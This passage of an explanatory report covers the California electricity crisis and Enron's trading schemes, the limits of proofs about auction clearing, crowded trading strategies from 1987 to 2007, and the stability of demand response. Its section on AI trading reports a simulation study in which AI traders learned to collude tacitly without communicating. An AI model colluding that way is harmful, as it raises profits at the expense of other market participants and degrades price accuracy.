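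The state had also frozen the retail rates that most households and businesses paid. While wholesale prices were below those rates, the utilities used the difference to pay off old investments. When wholesale prices rose above the frozen rates, the utilities took the loss, and their customers had no added reason to use less electricity.

### What the clearing procedure took as given

In simplified form, each seller i offers up to k<sub>i</sub> megawatts (MW) at a price b<sub>i</sub>, and customers need D megawatts. The auction chooses how much to accept from each seller, q<sub>i</sub>, so as to

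minimize Σ b<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>, subject to Σ q<sub>i</sub> = D and 0 ≤ q<sub>i</sub> ≤ k<sub>i</sub>

and the highest accepted offer sets the price. A verifier can prove that no other choice would have a lower total. But the choice is the cheapest way to supply the state only if each b<sub>i</sub> is the seller's real cost and each k<sub>i</sub> is all the capacity the seller could run. The congestion procedure relied on similar assumptions: that the customers in a schedule existed, that they were where the schedule put them, and that the scheduled power would flow.

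### Withholding

Suppose customers need 880 MW whatever the price, and the market has these plants:

| Owner | Capacity | Running cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies | 600 MW | $40 |
| Firm A | 200 MW | $40 |
| Firm A | 100 MW | $60 |
| Other companies | 300 MW | $150 |

If everyone offers all their capacity at cost, the auction accepts the 800 MW that costs $40 and 80 MW from Firm A's $60 plant. The price is $60, and Firm A makes $4,000 an hour, all of it from its cheaper plant.

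If Firm A keeps the $60 plant out of the auction, the auction has to accept 80 MW at $150, which becomes the price for everyone. Firm A's other plant then makes $22,000, and buyers pay $132,000 instead of $52,800. Only $7,200 of the increase is a net loss, from running more expensive plants than necessary. The other $72,000 is a transfer to sellers, and three-quarters of it goes to companies that withheld nothing.

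Shutting a plant, or pretending it has broken down, is physical withholding. Firm A can get the same result through economic withholding, by offering the plant at $500. If it knows its rivals' costs, it can do better by offering the plant at $149, just below those costs. It then sells 80 MW at that price and makes $28,920. In every case the auction correctly minimizes the total of the bids it received.

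On a hot day, demand rises to 1,150 MW. The market has only 1,100 MW without Firm A's $60 plant, so rivals' costs no longer limit what Firm A can bid. If it offers the plant at the $750 cap, the auction has to accept 50 MW of it and pay every seller $750. The hour then costs buyers $862,500, compared with $172,500 if everyone bids at cost. With a $250 cap, Firm A's best choice is still to bid at the cap, but the hour costs $287,500.

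Only the amount the state needs from Firm A's plants differs between the two days, and in California that amount rose sharply in 2000. FERC's staff report that the summer was one of the hottest in 106 years and that hydroelectric output in the Northwest, which usually helps supply California in summer, fell by 14 percent. Borenstein and colleagues find that between the late summers of 1999 and 2000, total demand rose by only 6 percent, but average imports fell from 6,764 to 3,627 MW. Gas- and oil-burning plants inside the state therefore had to supply about 10,000 MW on average, up from 5,700.

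Those plants also cost more to run. A pipeline rupture in August 2000 reduced gas deliveries to the region, and gas stocks were low before the winter. Between May and August, the price of permits to emit nitrogen oxides rose from about $6 to $35 a pound. For an efficient gas plant that needed these permits, the increase added between $29 and $44 to the cost of a megawatt-hour, based on emission rates from FERC's staff. The utilities could do little to protect themselves because state rules restricted their use of long-term contracts.

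Several companies' bids fell with the cap, as Firm A's would. Mirant, Williams, Dynegy and Reliant offered some units at or near $750 in May and June but offered the same units below $200 in September, when the cap was $250, according to an analysis that California agencies and utilities gave FERC. Their bids fell even though gas had become about 60 percent more expensive, which raised an inefficient plant's fuel cost from about $56 per megawatt-hour in May to $90 in September.

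The companies replied that no rule required them to bid at cost. Some plants had permits for only a limited number of running hours, so their owners had reason to save those hours for higher prices. The companies also cited start-up costs and the risk of having to buy replacement power if a plant failed. FERC's staff rejected the argument about limited hours because bids fell as the summer went on. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the price cap was also lowered, which reduced what a company could earn by waiting. But the Exchange price reached $750 only ten times in May and June, so a plant that could run for hundreds of hours had little reason to wait for that price.

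### False schedules

The utilities also had reasons to misstate their plans. If a utility expected power on the Exchange to cost more than the real-time cap, it could buy less a day ahead and get the rest at the capped price. On August 26, 2000, PG&E expected its customers to use 9,060 MW between noon and 1 p.m. It offered to buy that much only if the price was $75 or less, and half as much at $200. The price in its zone was $249, so PG&E bought 3,813 MW and left more than 5,000 MW to the real-time auction, which was meant for small corrections.

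This tactic lowered the Exchange price, but it raised the real-time price and left the operator searching for large amounts of power at the last minute. The utilities considered it a way to keep costs down. FERC's staff concluded that the utilities had knowingly submitted false schedules.

Enron, a Houston energy trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001, overstated demand, where the utilities had understated it, in a trade it called Fat Boy. Scheduled supply had to match scheduled consumption, so a company with spare generation and no customers for it could not schedule that generation. If Enron had 100 MW to spare, it would schedule 100 MW of consumption that did not exist, run the plant and collect the real-time price for the surplus. The trade exploited the assumption that scheduled consumption was real, but it also offset some of the utilities' underscheduling. The operator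 knew about the practice, and Reliant told FERC that the operator had created an artificial customer location so that Reliant could submit a balanced schedule. FERC's staff concluded that Fat Boy alone did not set the real-time price.

In Load Shift, Enron misreported where its customers would use electricity. It would schedule, for example, 100 MW too much consumption in the south and 100 MW too little in the north. The total was right, but the schedules seemed to require an extra 100 MW of transmission from north to south. If this raised the congestion charge, holders of the rights to the line's congestion revenue would gain. Enron had paid $3.6 million for 62 percent of those rights on one of the two main links, and collected about $33 million on that link in July and August 2000.

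Enron profited mostly from other companies' responses to the rules. FERC's staff found that Enron had generally failed to move the congestion charge. PG&E and Southern California Edison usually set the charge through their own bids, and the grid operator's analysts blamed the congestion on the utilities' efforts to lower their costs.

The Death Star strategy earned payments for relieving congestion without moving any power. Suppose the lines from north to south are full. A trader schedules 100 MW from south to north, and the operator pays for the relief. The trader then schedules the same 100 MW back to the south over lines that belong to other utilities. The two schedules cancel out, so no power flows and the congestion remains. If the operator pays $20 per megawatt and the other utilities charge $5 for their lines, the trader makes $1,500 an hour. The operator's software was a partial model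 of the western grid that covered only the lines under the operator's control, so it left out the return path.

In Wheel Out, a simpler strategy, the trader scheduled power over a line that was closed or full, knowing that the operator would cancel the schedule but still make a congestion payment. In an early episode in May 1999, Enron scheduled 2,900 MW over a line with room for 15 MW.

Enron also sold reserves (plants on standby for emergencies) to the operator and bought them back at a lower price before they were due. The rules allowed this if the plants existed, but in the version called Get Shorty, Enron sold reserves from plants that did not exist. Enron and four other companies gained more than $57 million by buying back reserves. Enron's share was $5 million, and the records do not show how much of the total involved nonexistent plants.

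In the scheme known as Ricochet, a company avoided the price cap by buying power on the Exchange, sending it to a partner outside California for a fee, and selling it back to the operator the next day as an import. The rules effectively treated the returning power as new supply, and the operator would pay more than the cap for it if it was short of power by then. The operator's data suggest that ten companies may have made close to $10 million this way in the first week of December 2000. FERC's staff judged ordinary exports differently, writing that selling power where no cap applied was a rational choice for each company, although the exports together added to the shortage.

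The trades made Enron notorious, and two of its traders had pleaded guilty to federal charges by early 2003, but the effect on prices is uncertain. FERC's staff could not reliably match transactions to strategies. The grid operator's analysts concluded that the trades did not cause the winter's blackouts, which they attributed to limited supply and too little transmission capacity. FERC's staff concluded that supply shortfalls and a "fatally flawed market design" were the root causes of the crisis and made manipulation much easier.

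### Splitting the bill between cost, scarcity and market power

To separate these causes, Borenstein and colleagues estimated what the price would have been in each hour from June 1998 to October 2000 if every company had offered its power at cost. They did this in four steps:

1. They took total demand and subtracted the output of nuclear, wind, solar and other plants that ran whatever the price, along with the actual output of hydroelectric and geothermal plants.
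2. They subtracted imports, after using outside suppliers' bids to estimate how much less they would have sold at a lower price.
3. They calculated the running cost of each fossil-fuel plant in the state from its efficiency, fuel price, maintenance and pollution permits, then ranked the plants from cheapest to most expensive.
4. They removed plants at random, according to each one's usual breakdown rate, and recorded the cost of the last plant needed to meet the remaining demand. They repeated this 100 times for each hour and averaged the results.

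The average is the competitive price. The excess payment in an hour is then

(actual price − competitive price) × (power paid for at the market price)

For June to October, the bill divides as follows:

| | 1999 | 2000 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $0.95 billion | $2.43 billion | 21% |
| Competitive rents | $0.71 billion | $2.10 billion | 20% |
| Market power | $0.38 billion | $4.45 billion | 59% |
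| Total | $2.04 billion | $8.98 billion | |

Competitive rents are the profits that cheaper plants would earn even if everyone bid at cost. When expensive gas raises the cost of the last plant needed, the price rises for every seller, including dam owners, who burn no gas. Costs and competitive rents alone would have brought the 2000 bill to $4.53 billion, more than twice the total for 1999.

The last column describes the increase in spending. Market power accounted for about half of the total 2000 bill. About $350 million of that was a net loss, because expensive plants and imports replaced cheaper plants that could have run. The rest was a transfer from buyers to sellers.

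Borenstein and colleagues found almost no gap between price and cost in the two winters before the crisis, so a regulator who tested the market then would have found little wrong. The gap grew as the state relied more on its fossil-fuel plants. For a given level of demand on those plants, however, the market performed about as well in 2000 as in the previous two years. The gap apparently grew because the companies had the same opportunities as before in many more hours, with higher costs to mark up, and not because they became greedier or more skillful.

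### Objections to the estimate

The economist Timothy Brennan argued in *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* (*Regulation*, 2003) that comparing prices with running costs exaggerates market power, because a competitive price also has to cover the cost of building the plant. In his example, a plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and $76,500 per megawatt a year to build and maintain. If demand reaches the industry's full capacity in only 450 hours a year, the price in those hours has to be $200 per megawatt-hour, or nobody will build the plant. Comparing that price with the $30 running cost would wrongly suggest that sellers have market power.

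Brennan is right about the principle, which weakens one of the FERC staff's arguments. The staff estimated the full cost of power from a new plant at less than $100 per megawatt-hour, but assumed that the plant would produce 60 percent of its maximum output over the year. A plant that runs only in the busiest hours has to recover its cost from far fewer sales.

The objection weakens the 59 percent figure less. When capacity ran out in a simulated hour, Borenstein and colleagues set the competitive price at the cap, so they did not count high prices in a true shortage as market power. High prices also lasted far longer than recovering fixed costs over 450 hours would require. The monthly averages in their study imply that a plant with running costs equal to the competitive price would have earned about $149,000 per megawatt above those costs from June to August 2000, nearly twice the annual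 fixed cost in Brennan's example.

Brennan also notes that high profits can be legitimate during a shortage that lasts until new plants open. He thinks the better test is to look for plants that could have made money at the market price but did not run, and then check the owners' explanations. Some evidence of this kind exists. A study by Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn, cited by Borenstein and colleagues, found that large California firms withheld output. Reliant agreed to a $13.8 million settlement over two days of physical withholding, according to FERC's *Addressing the 2000–2001 Western Energy Crisis* (2005).

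Neither export opportunities nor start-up costs explain much of the gap between price and cost. Sellers said they could have earned more in neighboring states, but California was a net exporter in only 17 of the 22,681 hours studied. Start-up costs came to about $39 million over the whole period, less than 1 percent of the estimated market power.

Breakdowns are a more serious problem for the estimate. Borenstein and colleagues used normal breakdown rates instead of actual outages, because a company can time an outage to raise the price. But old plants were running much harder than usual in 2000, and FERC staff reported that outages increased. If many of these outages were genuine, fewer plants were available than in the simulation, and some of what Borenstein and colleagues attributed to market power was due to scarcity.

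The simulation is also a partial model, since it takes fuel prices as given. FERC's staff later found that traders had reported false gas prices, and that Reliant's rapid buying and selling had pushed up the price of gas in southern California. The staff estimated that this trading added $8.54 per million British thermal units in December 2000, more than the full price of gas that September. December 2000 falls outside the period that Borenstein and colleagues studied, but an analyst who applied their method to it would count the effects of this trading as production cost.

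Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures every departure from competitive pricing, including confusion and poor judgment. They estimate the excess over the 29 months at $5.55 billion, with a standard error of $1.19 billion that accounts only for random breakdowns. However, several of their assumptions, such as treating outside suppliers as price-takers, would make the estimate too low. The evidence for a large role for market power is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 59 percent.

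### What regulators changed

In December 2000, FERC ended the requirement to trade through the Power Exchange, ordered market monitoring and introduced a penalty for underscheduling. The Exchange stopped operating the next month, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. In June, FERC ordered generators to offer their available power and imposed new price limits in California and its neighbors. Market prices never reached the California limits. The market stabilized, but so much changed within a few months that the improvement can't be attributed to any single measure.

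Letting utilities buy more power in advance reduced the incentive to withhold. If Firm A has already sold the output of its 200 MW plant at $60, shutting its other plant on the 880 MW day gains it nothing, because it no longer receives the higher price on those 200 MW. Offering the other plant's output at $149 still raises its profit, but by $7,120 instead of $24,920.

Since 2009 California has set a separate price at each node, a point where power enters or leaves the grid. A company that moves a megawatt from node A to node B receives the difference in price, p<sub>B</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>. If it schedules the same megawatt back, it receives p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>, and the two payments cancel. Death Star therefore earns nothing if the operator's model includes both halves of the loop. It can still earn money if part of the loop uses lines outside the operator's control, which is why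 FERC's staff had recommended a single congestion system for the whole West.

Nodal prices do not prevent withholding, though they can make it easier to see how few suppliers can serve a congested area. In these areas the operator uses bid mitigation, in which software tests whether a supplier faces enough competition and, if not, replaces a high bid with an estimate of the plant's cost. On the 1,150 MW day, it would replace Firm A's $750 bid with one near $60, and the price would fall to $150. The method depends on a good estimate of cost.

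FERC also adopted rules against manipulation in November 2003, and by April 2005 its settlements over the crisis totaled $4.3 billion. Penalties lower the profit a company can expect from exploiting a flaw in the market rules, provided that someone detects the trade, but they leave the flaw in place.

### Later cases in redesigned markets

The new California market still made payments outside the energy price, such as make-whole payments, which cover a plant's start-up and running costs when the market price does not. According to FERC's investigators, JPMorgan's energy trading unit used 12 bidding strategies in California and the Midwest from September 2010 to November 2012 to collect such payments at premium rates, often for plants that were too expensive to run at market prices. In 2013 the unit agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned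 profits. It admitted the facts in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

Many European markets still use large pricing zones, and Great Britain has a single national price. Trading in these markets does not account for congestion inside a zone. The grid operator relieves this congestion afterward through redispatch, paying some plants to produce less and others to produce more.

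A plant owner who expects this can profit without generating anything. Suppose the market price is £60 per MWh, and a plant behind a congested line costs £70 per MWh to run, so it would normally stay off. The owner sells 100 MW at £60 anyway, then offers to buy it back from the operator at £20 instead of generating it. If the operator accepts, the owner makes £4,000 an hour, and the original sale has added 100 MW to the congestion that the operator is paying to relieve.

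British license rules forbid generators to profit excessively from congestion. In 2023 SSE Generation agreed to pay £9.78 million after the regulator, Ofgem, found that it had charged too much to reduce output at its Foyers hydroelectric storage plant in Scotland. That case concerned the price of the reduction. It is harder to prove that an owner sold power only in order to reverse the sale, because such a sale looks like any other.

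### What a proof of correct clearing would have caught

Suppose someone had proved in 1998 that California's auction always accepts the cheapest set of offers. Withholding would not have contradicted the proof, because bids and capacities are inputs. In the example, the proof holds whether Firm A offers the $60 plant at $60, at $750 or not at all.

A stricter specification could have exposed some of the congestion trades, for example by requiring that schedules never earn money if they put no power onto the grid and take none off. A verifier would then have found Wheel Out, since the software could pay for canceled flows on lines with no available capacity. It would have found Death Star only if the world model included the other utilities' lines, because the half of the loop on the operator's own network looks like a real delivery.

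Fat Boy and Load Shift would have passed both checks. A schedule with invented customers has the same form as an honest one, and the operator can tell them apart only by comparing schedules with meter readings afterward. The proof would cover withholding only if it included the bids that companies would choose under the rules. That requires either a model of their best responses or a rule under which an honest bid is always the best one.

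A simpler test can flag the most dangerous hours without predicting any bids. For each company, the operator subtracts that company's capacity from the total and checks whether the rest can meet demand. In the example, the other companies have 900 MW, so the test flags the 1,150 MW day, when only the cap limits what Firm A can charge. It does not flag the 880 MW day, although Firm A can still raise the price from $60 to $150.

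The test works only if the operator knows who controls each plant. In California, FERC's staff found that Enron had directed other companies' plants and shared the profits under agreements it had never disclosed to the regulator.

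## Trading strategies that stop working when many adopt them

Many investment funds look for patterns in past prices, such as a tendency for stocks to recover after a bad day, and program computers to trade on them. That trading can make a pattern disappear. Nobody had formally verified the strategies described here, but testing them on past prices has the same weakness as a proof that holds prices fixed, because neither accounts for how the trades change prices.

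### What a test on past prices leaves out

A fund usually tests a strategy by calculating what it would have earned at past prices. Like the test of the battery program on New York prices, this calculation leaves out how the fund's own trades would change the prices it pays.

Suppose a strategy picks stocks that will rise by 50 basis points, or half a percent, more than the rest of the market. This is its edge. Suppose also that each $1 billion invested in those stocks raises the average price that buyers pay by 10 basis points. If selling them later costs nothing, the results are:

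| Money following the strategy | Edge in past prices | Cost of price impact | Edge left | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50 | 10 | 40 | $4 million |
| $2.5 billion | 50 | 25 | 25 | $6.25 million |
| $5 billion | 50 | 50 | 0 | $0 |

The strategy's capacity is $5 billion, the amount that can be invested in it before price impact eliminates the edge. One fund investing $1 billion earns 40 basis points after price impact. If five such funds use the strategy, the test on past prices predicts a combined profit of $25 million, but price impact leaves them with none.

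A careful fund would measure its own price impact and lower its forecast to 40 basis points. If all five funds did this, each would be right about the effect of its own trades but would still earn nothing, because its forecast left out the effect of the other four funds' trades.

### The square-root rule

The example uses linear impact, in which twice the volume moves the price twice as far. Measurements usually show a slower increase. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) describes decades of studies in which the price moves roughly with the square root of the amount traded. A common way to write the rule is

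price impact = c × σ × √(Q/V)

where Q is the size of the whole order, V is the market's daily volume, σ is the size of a typical daily price movement and c is a constant. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) reports that the rule holds approximately across different markets, periods and trading styles.

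Recent tests support the square-root law. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) examined Apple shares from December 2024 to August 2025 and found that a square-root curve fit much better than a straight line. The estimate of c was 0.69, so buying 1 percent of a day's volume would move the price by about 7 percent of a typical daily movement. Correcting for bias halves that figure. Public trading records do not identify traders, so the study had to infer which small trades belonged to one large order. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) avoided this problem by using Tokyo records that identify traders. It found the same curve even for the small orders into which traders split a large one, provided the market had time to absorb them.

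If trading $1 billion still costs 10 basis points, five funds would pay 22 basis points under the square-root rule instead of the 50 under linear impact, which leaves them 28 after costs. The edge would last until $25 billion was invested in the strategy, so a fund that assumed linear impact would give up on it too early.

*Co-impact* (2018) finds that when several institutions trade in the same direction, the square-root rule applies to their combined volume. A fund that invests $10 million alone pays 1 basis point, but it pays 20 if others are investing $4 billion in the same stocks. A fund that measured its costs before the strategy became popular would underestimate them by a factor of 20.

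In the data used for *Co-impact*, the rule held fairly well for orders between about 0.1 and 10 percent of market volume. The $25 billion estimate is therefore plausible only in a market that trades at least $250 billion over the same period. The rule also describes normal trading, so a fund that has to sell everything in a day may face a much larger price change.

### Decay after publication

Profits can shrink over years as more people trade on the same pattern. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured this for 97 characteristics that published studies had linked to stock returns, such as a company's size or recent share price gains. For most of these characteristics, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares and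 selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.

On average, these portfolios earned 0.58 percent a month during the years the original studies covered. Returns were 26 percent lower between the end of those years and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication.

Some of the fall comes from overfitting. A researcher who tries hundreds of characteristics will find a few that predicted returns by chance. These patterns fail in new data whether or not anyone has read the study, so the 26 percent fall before publication includes all the overfitting. It may also include some early trading by people who had seen drafts, though widespread trading on a pattern mostly begins after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to trading by investors who learned of the pattern from the publication.

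Trading also became cheaper during this period, which could have reduced the returns on every such strategy. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each portfolio with the average of the others in the same month. By this measure, returns were still 53 percent lower after publication, but more of the decline had happened before publication, and the part they could attribute to publication shrank from 32 to about 23 percentage points.

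They could not see who was trading, but other evidence fits their explanation. Trading volume in the affected stocks rose after publication, and so did short selling of the stocks with low predicted returns. Returns also fell less in stocks that were expensive or risky to trade, where funds would be less inclined to exploit the pattern.

The exact percentages are less certain. An earlier draft by McLean and Pontiff (2013) covered 82 characteristics and put the falls at about 10 and 35 percent. The 25-point gap between these figures is close to the later 32, but the first figure, the estimate of overfitting, more than doubled between versions. Hou, Xue and Zhang gave less weight to very small companies in *Replicating Anomalies* (2020) and found that 65 percent of 452 published patterns failed a standard statistical test. Many patterns may therefore have been weak from the start, or confined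 to stocks that a large fund could not invest much in.

Jacobs and Müller studied 39 national stock markets in *Anomalies across the globe* (2020) and found a reliable fall in strategies' returns after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere can read the same journals, so publication cannot be the whole explanation. Higher trading costs may have kept funds from using the strategies abroad, or something else may have changed in the American market.

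McLean and Pontiff also found that after a strategy was published, its returns moved more closely with those of other published strategies. They suggest that the same investors were trading on many of these strategies. If those investors had to sell, the strategies could lose money at the same time.

### How one sale can force others

Suppose five funds hold the same stocks. Each has invested $100 million of its own money and $900 million of borrowed money, so its leverage, the ratio of assets to its own money, is 10 to 1. One fund has to sell everything quickly to cover losses elsewhere. Buyers are scarce, and the $1 billion sale lowers the stocks' prices by 2 percent.

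Each of the other funds loses $20 million, a fifth of its own money. With $80 million left, each fund can hold only $800 million of stock at the same leverage, so it must sell $180 million. The four funds together sell $720 million, which at the same rate lowers the price by another 1.4 percent and forces more sales. Each round of sales is smaller than the last in this example, but higher leverage or fewer buyers could make the rounds grow.

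A fund that tested its strategy only on years without such a sale would find no sign of this risk. Spreading money over hundreds of stocks would not remove the risk either if the other funds held the same ones.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

In the 1980s, pension funds and other large investors used a method called portfolio insurance to limit their losses. A computer model calculated how much of the portfolio to keep in stocks at each level of the market, and the fund sold as prices fell. It usually sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index. Under a typical model, a fund would sell more than 20 percent of the portfolio after a 10 percent fall in the market. Selling this way can protect a fund as long as someone will buy at close to the current price.

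By October 1987, investors were using the method on $60 billion to $90 billion of stocks, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated that month's crash for the US government. Pension funds that adopted it had typically bought more stocks because they expected to be able to sell quickly if prices fell.

Stock prices fell about 10 percent between Wednesday, October 14, and Friday, October 16, after poor trade figures and a proposal to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. According to their models, the insured funds should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could predict the remaining sales and sold ahead of them. On Monday the insured funds sold about $4 billion of futures and $1.7 billion of stocks, and the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. The task force concluded that investors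 had relied on an "illusion of liquidity", since the market could absorb limited sales but not sales by everyone at once.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, gave a different account. Its *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) examined the theory that portfolio insurance and index arbitrage together caused the crash. Index arbitrageurs bought futures when they were cheap relative to stocks and sold the stocks, which carried price falls from the futures market to the stock market. The report found that the insured funds' heaviest selling did not coincide with the weakest futures prices. It also noted that one group of mutual funds, which was not following portfolio insurance, accounted for 34 percent of New York Stock Exchange volume in Monday's first half hour.

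Their strongest evidence is that prices stayed low. A week later, when index arbitrage had almost stopped, the Dow was only 55 points above Monday's close. If forced sales had caused the whole 508-point fall, prices should have recovered more once those sales ended. The CFTC staff attributed the crash to a massive change in investors' perceptions. That could explain why stocks became cheaper, but it does not rule out the task force's narrower claim that mechanical selling made the fall faster and deeper. In 1993, the Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* still described the theory of interacting strategies as perhaps the most widely held view.

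### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy and institutional investors. It looked for pairs of similar investments whose prices had moved unusually far apart and bet that the gap would narrow. The gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the bets worthwhile. It earned about 40 percent a year in 1995 and 1996. By August 1998 it held more than $125 billion of assets, over 25 times the $4.8 billion of its own money it had started the year with.

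On August 17, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world moved to safer assets, and the gaps widened in many markets at once. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month. It tried to sell, but some of its positions were so large that they were hard to sell without further losses. In September, 14 financial firms put in about $3.6 billion and took 90 percent of the fund.

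*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999), found that LTCM's models had underestimated both its risk and the effect of its own positions on markets. The models relied on calmer periods, when losses in different countries seldom coincided. LTCM had spread its money across countries, but most of it depended on the same bet, that gaps would narrow.

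Other firms held positions related to LTCM's. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report to Congress, says the Federal Reserve feared that a rapid sale of all these positions would threaten already unsettled markets. It is hard to say how much of LTCM's loss came from sales by firms with similar trades, because the Russian crisis gave almost everyone a reason to avoid the same risky assets.

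### Quantitative funds in August 2007

The losses of August 2007 are better evidence of crowding, because little other news could explain how they began. From August 7 to 9, several funds that used computer models to buy some stocks and sell others short suffered record losses. They had designed their portfolios to be unaffected by the overall market, which rose on the first two of those days. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which are practically impossible under standard risk models.

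The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the previous day's worst-performing stocks and sells short the best. Before trading costs, its average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to competition, better technology, lower volatility and changes in how exchanges work.

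Funds could make up for lower returns by borrowing more. A fund using leverage of 2 to 1 in 1998 would have needed almost 9 to 1 in 2007 to earn the same return from the strategy. The gradual decline in returns may therefore have made a sudden loss more dangerous.

The simulated strategy lost 6.85 percent over the three days, then regained 5.92 percent on August 10. With leverage of 8 to 1, the loss is about 27 percent and the gain about 24 percent. A fund that started with $100 million and kept its positions would have ended the four days down about $4 million. Halving its positions after the second day would have left it down about $10 million, and selling everything after the third day would have left it down about $27 million. Selling looked prudent to each manager, but it added to the other funds' losses.

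Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its stocks rapidly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Other funds held similar stocks because they had analyzed the same historical data with similar methods. The quick recovery supports this explanation, since prices should rebound when forced sales stop. The same simulated strategy showed no comparable stress in August 1998, when fewer funds used such strategies and those that did probably borrowed less.

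Khandani and Lo called their conclusions tentative because they had only indirect evidence and could not identify the seller. Their later paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), uses detailed transaction data and concludes that the selling began earlier, in July. It also gives a second cause, which is that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew some of their money from August 8, so each forced sale would have moved prices further.

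### AI trading systems

Financial authorities worry that AI could make such episodes more common. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms relied on the same few models or data sources, they might take similar positions and then act alike in a crisis. The committee was describing a possible future and did not measure existing trades.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee gave language models the tasks from earlier laboratory studies of herding, which is when traders ignore their own information and copy others. The models relied mostly on their own information and herded less than people had. When instructed to maximize profit, they could be led to herd when herding was the best choice.

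This is reassuring about copying, but Khandani and Lo's explanation of the 2007 quant fund losses does not require any fund to copy another. If many firms give the same news to copies of one language model, the copies may all recommend the same trade even though none can observe the others. An experiment that gives each trader different private information does not test for this.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) that AI traders may also trade too little. Without communicating, their simulated traders learned by trial and error to earn more than they normally would under competition. In the five-fund example, the funds would earn the most together by investing $500 million each, which would leave an edge of 25 basis points. Trading less would slow the decay of a strategy, but prices would reflect the traders' information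 less accurately. Whether this restraint lasts depends on how the algorithms keep learning from one another's trades.

None of these works measured crowding among AI systems in a live market. To measure it, a regulator would need to know both what firms hold and which models they use. Each of LTCM's lenders knew about its own dealings with the fund but not the fund's total positions. A firm trying to prove a limit on its trading losses has the same difficulty, because it knows its own holdings but can only estimate how much others would sell at the same time.

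## Whether a policy and the responses to it settle down

Operators usually collect new data after deploying a policy and update it, and people then respond to the update. The changes may shrink with each round until the policy and the responses settle, or they may grow. A proof about any single round can be correct in either case.

### Demand that reacts to the last price

Suppose smart appliances decide how much power to use by looking at the price in the previous period. For every £1 that price was higher, they use d fewer megawatts (MW) now. With b as the price slope, the price in period t is

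p(t) = constant − b·d·p(t−1)

Suppose b is £0.02 per megawatt, as in the battery example, and the price stays at £50 unless something disturbs it. A power station then fails for one period, and the price jumps to £60.

| Period | Price if d = 30 | Price if d = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £60.00 | £60.00 |
| 1 | £44.00 | £38.00 |
| 2 | £53.60 | £64.40 |
| 3 | £47.84 | £32.72 |
| 4 | £51.30 | £70.74 |
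| 5 | £49.22 | £25.12 |

With a response of 30 MW, b·d is 0.6, so each swing is 60 percent as large as the last and the price returns to £50. With 60 MW, b·d is 1.2, so each swing is 20 percent larger than the last. Real swings would stop growing once there were no more appliances to switch on or off, but they might never die out.

The price settles if b·d is below 1, which here means a response below 50 MW. That limit is the amount of power the rest of the market frees up when the price rises by £1. On the tight evening described earlier, the slope was £0.20, so the limit fell to 5 MW. The 30 MW response that was harmless in calm hours would then make b·d equal to 6.

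Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, found a similar condition for a more realistic market. In their model, the grid operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one and sets the price to match. Customers change their use in response to the price, which changes the operator's next forecast. Prices settle if the elasticity of demand is always smaller than the elasticity of supply, though some markets that fail this condition are also stable.

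Roozbehani and colleagues also simulated a day with prices that changed every five minutes. When nearly all demand responded to the price, volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time pricing. In another simulation, with a different cost curve and much more unresponsive demand, it was 2.3 times as high. They conclude that a small share of customers on real-time prices would not severely destabilize a grid, but a large share could. Their model doesn't limit how fast customers can change their use, and they note that such a limit would make the market less volatile.

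Slower reactions can also help the price settle. If the appliances in the example acted on the average of their old estimate and the latest price, the factor of 1.2 would become 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.2, or −0.1, and the price would settle almost at once. Averaging is less reliable when supply and demand are curved. In simulations by Roozbehani and colleagues, forecasts based on several past intervals could steady a moderately unstable market after a small disturbance, but not from every starting point. A more direct remedy is for customers to submit bids, so the operator can calculate the price at which supply equals demand instead of finding it by trial and error.

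### Car chargers that start together

A tariff with fixed cheap hours can't produce swings like these, because the price doesn't change with demand, but it can still create a new peak every night.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, measured this effect in Alberta, Canada. They randomly assigned 202 electric cars to three groups. Drivers in the first group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home in off-peak hours, which cut their price of power by about 19 percent. Drivers in the second earned the same amount at any hour but let software schedule their charging. The control group kept a flat rate.

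Few of the cars shared a real transformer, the device that connects a group of homes to the grid, so Bailey and colleagues put the cars into groups of ten and calculated how often each group would have overloaded one. Measured by excess energy, the off-peak payment reduced overloads by about 70 percent in peak hours but increased them by 133 percent in off-peak hours. On average, the highest demand on a transformer was 24 percent above the control group's with the off-peak payment and 17 percent below it with software scheduling.

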